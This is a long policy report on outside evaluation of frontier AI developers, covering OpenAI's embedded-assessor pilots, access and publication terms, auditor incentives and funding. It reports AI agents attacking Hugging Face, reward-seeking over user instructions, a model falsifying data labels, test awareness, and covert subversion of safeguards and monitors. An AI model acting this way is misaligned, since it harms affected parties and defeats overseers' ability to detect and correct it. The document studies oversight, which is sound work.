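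Few companies would give up legal privilege, but it could hinder METR after an incident, when a company's lawyers may direct the internal investigation. The exclusion of architecture might also matter for some safety questions. Anthropic's argument about sabotage depends partly on how much a model can reason without writing its thoughts down, and the model's design can affect that. Anthropic's exception for highly relevant details could solve this problem if the staff who approve requests don't treat every one as a threat to trade secrets.

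The letter and Anthropic both exclude customers' data. This protects users, but it also prevents METR's team from reading the conversations that would show how Claude affects them.

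## OpenAI's four pilots with outside assessors

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders employee-like access at OpenAI too. Altman made the promise after AI researchers were alarmed by details of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

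Ten days later OpenAI published four areas it wanted outside assessors to work on and seven principles for the work. The principles included time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

Apollo Research called for access equivalent to an employee's. It argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company is using a model internally, and many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

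On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models. The announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said the assessors would get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI presented the pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry, points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's earlier promise of greater access.

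### Four assessors, four questions

| Assessor | Question | What OpenAI opens |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developer, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some researchers |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | Samples of checkpoints and transcripts, and monitoring records, from that run |
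| Transluce | How well do OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating? | A few models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and documents arguing that models are safe |
| Goodfire | What do a model's internals reveal about problems in training? | Model internals |

Apollo Research has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. It will assess four claims:

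1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert the company's safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not draw out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo Research had recommended this approach in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026): evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. Specific claims make it harder for either side to give a vague verdict. For instance, one confirmed attempt at subversion would disprove the third claim, although it could not be fully proved by any number of records showing no such attempt.

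Apollo Research already has evidence that bears on the first claim. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. As training progressed, models could increasingly favour what they thought the grader would reward over what users had asked for. This shows that training can teach a model to pursue something other than its instructions, though it is not subversion. The two organisations have also jointly tested OpenAI's methods for preventing covert misbehaviour, so Apollo Research knows the subject well but may end up judging methods it helped to study.

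METR's assessment covers a single reinforcement learning run, the largest OpenAI had carried out. Within that run, METR would set its own priorities and design its own searches and experiments. Because it can sample transcripts as well as the monitoring records, it can look for misbehaviour that the monitors never flagged. But the assessment is limited to this run, which may not be typical. OpenAI's description of the assessment does not give its length, team size or payment. The two organisations have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the monitors, following an earlier exercise in which METR tried to find the monitors' weaknesses.

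Transluce has six weeks on site, starting in early December, to judge OpenAI's alignment tests. The quality of these tests matters because a model that deceives people can still pass a poor one. In an earlier review in 2025, outside assessors examined how OpenAI had estimated the worst that criminals could do with its open-weight model, gpt-oss. OpenAI changed its procedure in response, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

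On 3 December 2026, about when Transluce's access was due to start, OpenAI published *How we measure alignment*, its own account of these methods. It covers fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour, along with the weaknesses of each. Readers will be able to compare it with Transluce's report. Transluce and OpenAI also plan a fuller assessment, with broader access, in early 2027.

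Goodfire's researchers will use its software to monitor and debug training runs from the inside. Their main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. The work could make the models safer, since developers need to find faults during training, but it does little to help the public judge whether OpenAI's safety claims are true. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot looks a lot like contract work.

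Goodfire's business ties also complicate its role. Altman and other OpenAI leaders talked to Goodfire several times in summer 2026 while trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for $5 billion or more, but Goodfire reportedly turned it down. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, also backs Goodfire. Turning OpenAI down suggests some independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might later buy it.

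Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and provides the devices and workspace. OpenAI's general policy in 2025 was to offer every outside assessor payment that never depended on the results. Some assessors declined it.

### From a question to a published finding

Each pilot starts with an agreed scope. OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team before they can begin, and it can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company has good reason to check who will read its unreleased work, but the same power would let it turn away a known critic, and the public would probably learn of this only if the assessor disclosed it.

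Once inside, Transluce's staff can ask for more material, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. They can also run some of their own tests on the available models, so they do not have to rely entirely on the tests they are judging.

Information from employees has to pass through more steps, for example if an engineer wants to tell Apollo Research's team that a monitor stopped working for a weekend during training.

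1. **Contact.** If OpenAI has already approved the engineer as a contact, the two can talk. If it hasn't, Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before the conversation turns to anything substantive.
2. **Company confirmation.** Apollo Research cannot publish what it learned from the engineer unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, for example from the monitoring records.
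3. **Refusal.** If OpenAI declines to confirm the information, Apollo Research can disclose that and explain how it limits the conclusions.
4. **Redaction.** OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

Company confirmation is sensible because the engineer may have misunderstood the problem or may not know that a second monitor was running. A journalist would also look for another source. But OpenAI is also the company being assessed, so if it declines to confirm, readers cannot tell whether the engineer was wrong or the company was embarrassed. Under these rules, employees can probably help most by showing the assessors which records to read, because a finding based on records does not need OpenAI's confirmation.

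Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information". The second category is very broad, since an embedded assessor is there to see non-public information. Anthropic used a similar right heavily on METR's November assessment.

A second restriction bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If that model deceived its testers in ways that OpenAI's tests missed, Transluce could tell OpenAI and its board, but it could tell the public only if it found the same weakness in a released model. Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise in internal models.

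OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret, and publishing a flaw might help someone exploit it. A time limit would protect both interests better than a complete ban on publication. OpenAI's contracts from 2025 kept test results confidential only if the model was still unreleased on the proposed publication date, so an assessor could wait for the launch to publish. Transluce did not explain in its announcement whether its own restriction also ends at launch.

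If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access, redactions or other conditions, it first raises the disagreement with its contact at the company. It can then go to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can approach the committee directly if necessary. The committee will also receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, so some people outside OpenAI's management can see what the public version leaves out, though they still belong to the organisation being assessed. Transluce does not explain in its announcement who decides if the two sides cannot agree.

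These terms are a clear improvement on those OpenAI published in November 2025. Under the earlier terms, assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and the contract's terms were confidential. Apollo Research and Transluce can now publicly explain the conditions they work under.

| | OpenAI's 2025 contracts | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| What did OpenAI open? | Models before release, sometimes with raw reasoning or fewer safeguards | A few models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
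| Who set the questions? | Assessors chose the methods, within risk areas agreed with OpenAI | Transluce, about OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Who could refuse? | OpenAI | OpenAI, but Transluce can report what it refused |
| Who controlled publication? | OpenAI, through written approval | Transluce, subject to redactions and the bar on internal-only models |
| What followed a breach? | OpenAI could enforce the secrecy terms | No published penalty; disputes can go to the board committee |

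### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's promise and the start of the pilots, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of sharing confidential company information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

OpenAI said the three researchers had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). In a statement on 9 October, it described an internal investigation and a "significant breach of trust". The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026).

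Both accounts could be true, since an employee whose job includes working with outsiders can still tell them more than the company allows. The important questions are what the three shared and whether they had reason to think they were allowed to share it, and an outsider cannot answer them from the two statements.

The dismissals also affect how the rules on contact will work. A list of approved employees may reassure those on it that OpenAI wants them to talk. Everyone else has seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute over contact with outsiders. An engineer who isn't on the list would have to include the company in the conversation before sharing a concern with assessors. Some will say nothing, and the assessors will then have no refusal of information to report.

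### What a refusal does to a conclusion

Transluce has committed to reporting what extra access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo Research will name the questions it could not assess. These disclosures help readers decide how far to trust a reassuring result, though they don't reveal the missing evidence.

Suppose a reader starts out believing there is a 20% chance that a model once tried to disable a safeguard during internal use. If it did, the evidence is somewhere in the company's records. An assessor who reads all the records would find a real attempt 80% of the time and would never report a false one. Let π be the reader's initial probability and d the assessor's chance of finding a real attempt. If the assessor reports finding nothing, the probability that there was an attempt becomes

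π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + 1 − π).

With full access, a clean report lowers the reader's estimate of the chance of a problem from 20% to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. The same report lowers it less if the company withheld some of the records.

| What the assessor read | Chance of finding a real attempt | Probability of an attempt after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| All the records | 80% | 5% |
| A random half | 40% | 13% |
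| A half chosen to leave out any attempt | 0% | 20% |

In the last case the assessor has done weeks of honest work and the reader has learned nothing.

The refusal can also be evidence. Suppose a company with something to hide is twice as likely to withhold half the records as one with nothing to hide. Then π(1 − d) doubles in both the numerator and the denominator. Even if the assessor read a random half, the probability rises to 0.24/1.04, or about 23%. The reader should now be slightly more worried than before the assessment, although the assessor found nothing wrong.

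The reason for a refusal therefore matters as much as the amount withheld. A company would protect customers' names whether or not its model had misbehaved, so refusing to share them should not raise suspicion, but an unexplained refusal to share the monitoring records for one particular week might. A reader who did not know about any refusals would use the 5% figure in every case.

In September 2026, Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra for three days and could see the model's reasoning on only two of them. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In 41% to 51% of samples, however, GPT-6 Astra stated that it might be in a test. Apollo Research concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's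 alignment either way.

That caution was justified, even though the drop was large. Stated awareness alone probably cannot explain the drop. If GPT-6 Astra had behaved perfectly whenever it mentioned a test, and like GPT-5.6 Sol the rest of the time, it would still have falsified labels in around a fifth of runs. Either the newer model behaves better, or it often recognised the test without mentioning it, which models can do. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary internal use could help decide between these explanations, and Apollo Research's pilot is supposed to examine that behaviour.

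### How far the pilots fall short

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the pilots' assessors had "very narrow scopes" and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what outsiders are missing. METR's team at Anthropic faces fewer obstacles to talking with employees.

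Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. An employee who couldn't use Slack and could talk only to approved colleagues would hardly feel like an employee. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

Responding to NPR, OpenAI said that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and can ask OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

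Ahmad's argument is reasonable for some of the questions. To find misbehaviour in a training run, METR needs transcripts and checkpoints more than office conversations. But messages are essential for finding out what OpenAI's managers knew and how they reacted, for example when executives reportedly dismissed safety warnings before the hacking incidents. Slack also contains gossip, legal advice and personal matters, but OpenAI could limit access to the channels about safety and incidents.

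The lack of standards is a weaker excuse, because Anthropic had none to follow either when it gave METR broader access a month earlier. OpenAI also had detailed proposals to work from, including *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the non-profit research group GovAI published on 21 September. It recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate concerns. OpenAI's pilots offer a way to escalate concerns, and Apollo Research's two reports in a four-month project may come close to the recommended pace. But Transluce's six-week pilot is not continuous assessment, and a problem that appears after its staff leave would have to wait for the next agreement.

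Still, OpenAI had no legal duty to let any of these organisations in. Mowshowitz is glad that it chose credible assessors and useful investigations, and hopes that the pilots will lead to the access Altman promised. But the choice of subjects leaves a gap. GovAI wants assessments to cover at least three areas: how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models are aligned. The published plans for the pilots deal mainly with monitoring and alignment, and none of the four focuses on the security controls that failed to keep OpenAI's agents away from Hugging Face.

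## Who chooses and pays evaluators, and whether their findings change anything

OpenAI chose the four organisations in its pilots, and Anthropic chose METR and Accenture. Companies in many industries pick and pay the people who check them, and critics have long suspected that this produces lenient reports. Some of the best experimental evidence on this concerns factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat trial

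In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an Indian state, began requiring highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm that they hired and paid. Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than it usually cost to collect the required samples, so some auditors were probably making up readings.

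Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around two large cities. For two years, 240 plants kept the old system and 233 randomly selected plants used a new one with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned auditors at random, so a plant could not shop for a lenient one.
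2. A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning the plant.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated for each pollutant

(auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of the repeat readings,

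and averaged the results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, but the true figure was 59%, according to a summary by Duflo and colleagues. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors.

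Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut their emissions. If pollution followed a bell curve, a drop of that size would make an average plant cleaner than about 58% of plants under the old system.

The researchers tested the four changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another, because a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no repeat readings, and auditors would still profit from a reputation for leniency if they were not assigned at random.

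### What carries over to AI

An AI evaluator that a developer selects has a reason to be lenient, since it may want to be invited back. For tests that produce a number, a second team could check the results by rerunning some of the tests on the same version of the model. For example, it could rerun a random sample of Transluce's simulated conversations or some of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests.

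But pollution had an agreed measure and a legal limit, so two teams could sample the same chimney with the same equipment and check their results against the limit. Cotra points out that AI companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider can cleanly verify or disprove. When METR doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a dangerous model, nobody can settle the question by repeating a measurement. Rewarding evaluators for accuracy would then mean rewarding them for agreeing with whoever did the second check.

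AI results also go out of date faster, and the same input can produce different outputs by chance, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out. The repeat checks in Gujarat typically took place ten days after the audit. To allow similar checks, an AI company would need to preserve the exact version the first team tested.

Surprise repeat visits mattered in Gujarat because plants knew the dates of their audits and could run cleaner equipment on those days. Surprise tests are harder to run on AI models, which may detect a test from the prompt. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Transluce reported in August 2026 that models also behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The differences were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

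Gujarat's regulator could also fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity. Duflo and colleagues think the plants reduced pollution because they expected accurate reports to reach a regulator that punished the worst offenders. Honest AI evaluations may accomplish less if nobody has to act on them.

### How companies respond to findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Harvard research centre in November 2026, looked for public signs that companies had acted. Stephen Casper, who also led the 2024 paper on black-box access, and three co-authors collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026. They sorted the findings as follows:

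| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| Separate findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer, on hazards that developers' own safety frameworks recognise | 211 |
| Findings that met criteria for significant risk, which the team had set in advance | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |

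A company's action counted as a response only if the company documented a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. Of the significant findings, 154 (86%) had no such response. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

Companies may have addressed some of the 154 findings (86%) privately. The UK AI Security Institute helps developers fix weaknesses this way, and the study would count such a fix as no response. Even if companies had fixed half of the 154, 77 significant findings would remain, or 43% of the total. Outsiders cannot tell the real figure, which is itself a problem because customers don't know whether a reported danger still exists.

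The study ended before evaluators began working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, so it cannot show whether closer relationships lead to more action. It recommends formal procedures for responding to findings and checking the remedies, like those in industries such as drugs and transport. Requiring companies to reply publicly within a fixed time would be a modest start, since they could still reject a finding but would have to explain why.

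### Four levels of assurance

A company might reasonably respond differently to a two-week test than to a year-long investigation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. A high level means the audit's conclusion is reliable, even if that conclusion is that the model is unsafe.

| Level | What the auditor can claim | Access needed | Time | Expected readiness |
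|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | No glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | Several versions of the model, with raw reasoning and output probabilities, and some internal information | Weeks to a few months | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Direct evidence supports the company's claims in the areas examined | Grey-box access, samples of logs and training data, safety documents and interviews | Months at least | Early to mid-2026 |
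| AAL-3, high | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would have come to light | White-box access, training data, and authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The conclusion holds even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor | AAL-3 access plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Possibly late 2027 |

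Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year.

The higher levels are meant to prevent what the paper calls abstraction errors, in which an auditor examines one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. An AAL-1 auditor might correctly find that a released chatbot cannot help with a cyberattack, while the company uses a more dangerous model internally. An AAL-2 auditor would examine more of the company's practices but could still miss a secret training run. An AAL-3 auditor should catch most such runs.

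These levels matter most when an evaluator reports a reassuring result. The UK AI Security Institute needed only four days to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a simulated network, but showing that it couldn't would have taken longer. METR's team at Anthropic seems closest to AAL-2, because AAL-3 would let it examine anything, and Anthropic withholds the model architecture.

The independence rules also become stricter. AAL-1 requires ordinary disclosure of conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and requires auditors to have varied sources of income. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit, and an oversight body can inspect it, much as the engineering colleges checked Gujarat's auditors.

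Several of the paper's co-authors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if companies adopted its proposals. But the payment rule would stop evaluators from charging companies directly for the most valuable audits.

The paper also calls for an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that has overseen the auditors of public companies since 2002. That board has about 800 staff, probably more than the whole field of AI assurance, according to Fathom's *Congressional Briefing*.

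### Four ways to pay

Whoever pays an evaluator can influence its findings without ever asking for a change, simply by being able to stop paying.

| Source of money | Who could withdraw it | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company under evaluation | Be lenient, to win the next contract |
| Philanthropy | A few large donors | Study what donors care about, and avoid harming their investments |
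| Pooled fees | The body that runs the pool, or companies if payment is optional | Satisfy that body, and keep companies from leaving |
| Government | Ministers or legislators | Support official policy, or keep quiet |

**Developers.** The old system in Gujarat shows how badly it can go when those being evaluated choose and pay the evaluator. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

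Evaluators that take no money from developers can still depend on their help. METR is funded by donations, but developers have given it access to models and tokens (credits for running them). Academics also rely on companies for computing power, which influences the questions they ask, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

**Philanthropy.** Donors to evaluators may have their own stake in the AI companies. According to its fundraising page, METR cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce accepts them, and its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees. These were personal donations with no conditions attached, and Transluce took no money from the companies themselves.

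Transluce has since compared both companies' chatbots in its mental health evaluation and begun assessing OpenAI's alignment tests. Donors who work at Anthropic could benefit if OpenAI looked worse. There is no evidence that they influenced the results, and Transluce gives funders no editorial control and published its transcripts. But 38% is a large share of revenue to risk losing, and readers of such comparisons should know about it.

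A single large donor creates a different dependence. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave the research group Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies, governments and outside donors should fund non-profit evaluators together, so that no funder is indispensable. This would help an evaluator survive the loss of one donor, but it wouldn't protect the evaluator if all its donors wanted the same thing.

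**Pooled fees.** The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay them from industry fees, so developers would no longer choose their auditors or pay them directly.

The fees would be optional, however, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. A compulsory levy would prevent this, but the Gujarat trial did not test one because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves. There are also far fewer AI evaluators than the 42 audit firms that worked in the trial's first year, so random assignment could easily select one with a conflict of interest. The clearinghouse would have to exclude evaluators with conflicts before each draw.

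Government funding frees an evaluator from having to please a developer, but it can make the evaluator vulnerable to politics. The US testing center has already stopped publishing its reports. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a secret government framework for deciding which frontier models companies can release. The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the records, sued, and received 132 pages, which Marcus says revealed the framework only "very partly".

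Paying evaluators from pooled fees and having a neutral party assign them has the best experimental support, at least for tests that another team can repeat. For judgements about the risk of losing control of AI, using several evaluators with different funders is probably safer, because nobody can yet check which evaluator is right.

### Do evaluators share the companies' views?

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that changing who pays evaluators directly is not enough to make them independent. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities that in turn fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use resources where they do the most good and has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. Bak-Coleman asks how people would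 feel if the oil industry's overseers had similar ties to BP and Shell.

In the post *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1, the evaluators' shared standard, for asking whether staff work for a developer now but not whether they recently did or soon might. One person on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with the company, yet METR could correctly answer "no" when asked about simultaneous employment. A co-author of Transluce's mental health evaluation had previously consulted for OpenAI. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests from the past 48 months as relevant.

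Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives also consider evaluators too close to the companies. For instance, one lead investigator of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended, and METR has said it takes no funding from frontier labs. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

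That answer explains why the ties exist but doesn't make them harmless. METR deserves credit for disclosing the job talks, but removing that person from the assessment would have been better. A waiting period would be reasonable for lead investigators, even if it excluded some good candidates. Applying it to every technical specialist could leave too few people to do the work.

Working alongside a company's staff may strengthen these ties. Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, told Krywko that embedding auditors was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The Gujarat trial is somewhat reassuring because auditors with existing clients became more truthful when their incentives changed. But its auditors did not spend months inside a plant, and it used repeat checks to encourage honesty, which AI evaluations rarely do.

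Other critics think that even honest evaluators help the companies. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that evaluations shift the burden of proof from developers to evaluators. On this view, if experts cannot agree on whether a technology could cause human extinction, its makers should have to show that it is safe. This is a fair objection to treating a clean report as permission to release a model. It is a weaker objection to collecting evidence, which a regulator would need whoever had the burden of proof.

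It is also unclear which way the shared views would bias a verdict. People who fear catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while friends and future employees of a company might play it down. Shared views probably influence which questions evaluators study more than they influence the verdicts.

### The harms people meet most

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of third-party assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

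*Reality Check* (2025) explains that a test can show whether a model's answer is accurate or biased, but not what happens over time in the schools, hospitals and workplaces that use the model. For example, a hiring tool might pass a bias test and still discourage older people from applying because they expect a machine to reject them.

The recent arrangements support CDT's concern. OpenAI's four pilots all deal with how models behave or what happens in training, and METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customers' conversations. Brundage and colleagues include addiction and self-harm among the risks that auditors should cover, and Transluce has evaluated chatbots' responses to people in crisis. But a company can still hire an auditor to assess the risk of cyberattacks and nobody to assess the effects on its users. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) had already objected that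 policy proposals let companies choose which evaluations to run.

### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. An evaluator could spend months inside a company and learn little without both a clear claim to test and a method that could prove it wrong.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. Auditors mainly need access to people, Chiodo argued. Suppose 100 documents out of a million record a serious safety failure, and an auditor has time to read 500. Choosing at random, the auditor would find at least one of the 100 with a probability of

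1 − (1 − 500/1,000,000)^100 ≈ 5%.

Now suppose an employee points the auditor to a folder of 20,000 documents that contains 80 of the 100. Reading 500 of those at random would give a probability of

1 − (1 − 500/20,000)^80 ≈ 87%.

The auditor has read no more documents but knows where to look. AI search tools can also narrow the search if the auditor knows what to search for.

Evaluators also need suitable methods. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) report in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* that many existing practices are poorly suited to AI agents, which act on their own over long periods. An evaluator who watches an agent complete one task may learn little about what it will do after a week of work with other agents. Giving evaluators more access would not solve this problem if they used it to run the same short tests.

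### Letting the public help choose the questions

Users and other people affected by AI could fill some of these gaps if they had a say in what evaluators study. Medicine has a precedent in Britain's James Lind Alliance, which since 2004 has brought patients, carers and clinicians together to rank unanswered questions about particular illnesses. Researchers and funders can use the resulting lists.

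AI companies have tried something similar for the rules their models follow. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. The exercise showed that a company can turn public votes into instructions for a model, but it did not let the public decide what outside evaluators should investigate.

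A panel of randomly chosen citizens could set priorities for a pooled fund. Its members would hear from users, evaluators and companies, then rank the harms they most wanted evaluators to study. Random selection would limit the influence of organised campaigns, though the panel might still depend on experts to explain what was possible, as the academics who worked with Facebook did.

Complaints are a cheaper way to find questions for evaluators to study. A regulator could require an evaluation after receiving enough similar reports, such as accounts of chatbots encouraging delusions. But people can only report harms they notice. Someone whom a hiring tool rejects unfairly may never learn that the decision was automated, and reports of a catastrophe would come only after it had happened.

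For that reason, the public should probably control only part of the budget. If a $10 million fund reserved $2 million for the panel's questions, that would pay for about three to six audits at AAL-1 prices, or at most two at AAL-2 prices. Evaluators could spend the rest on less visible risks. The panel would also need the right to have its questions answered with company data.
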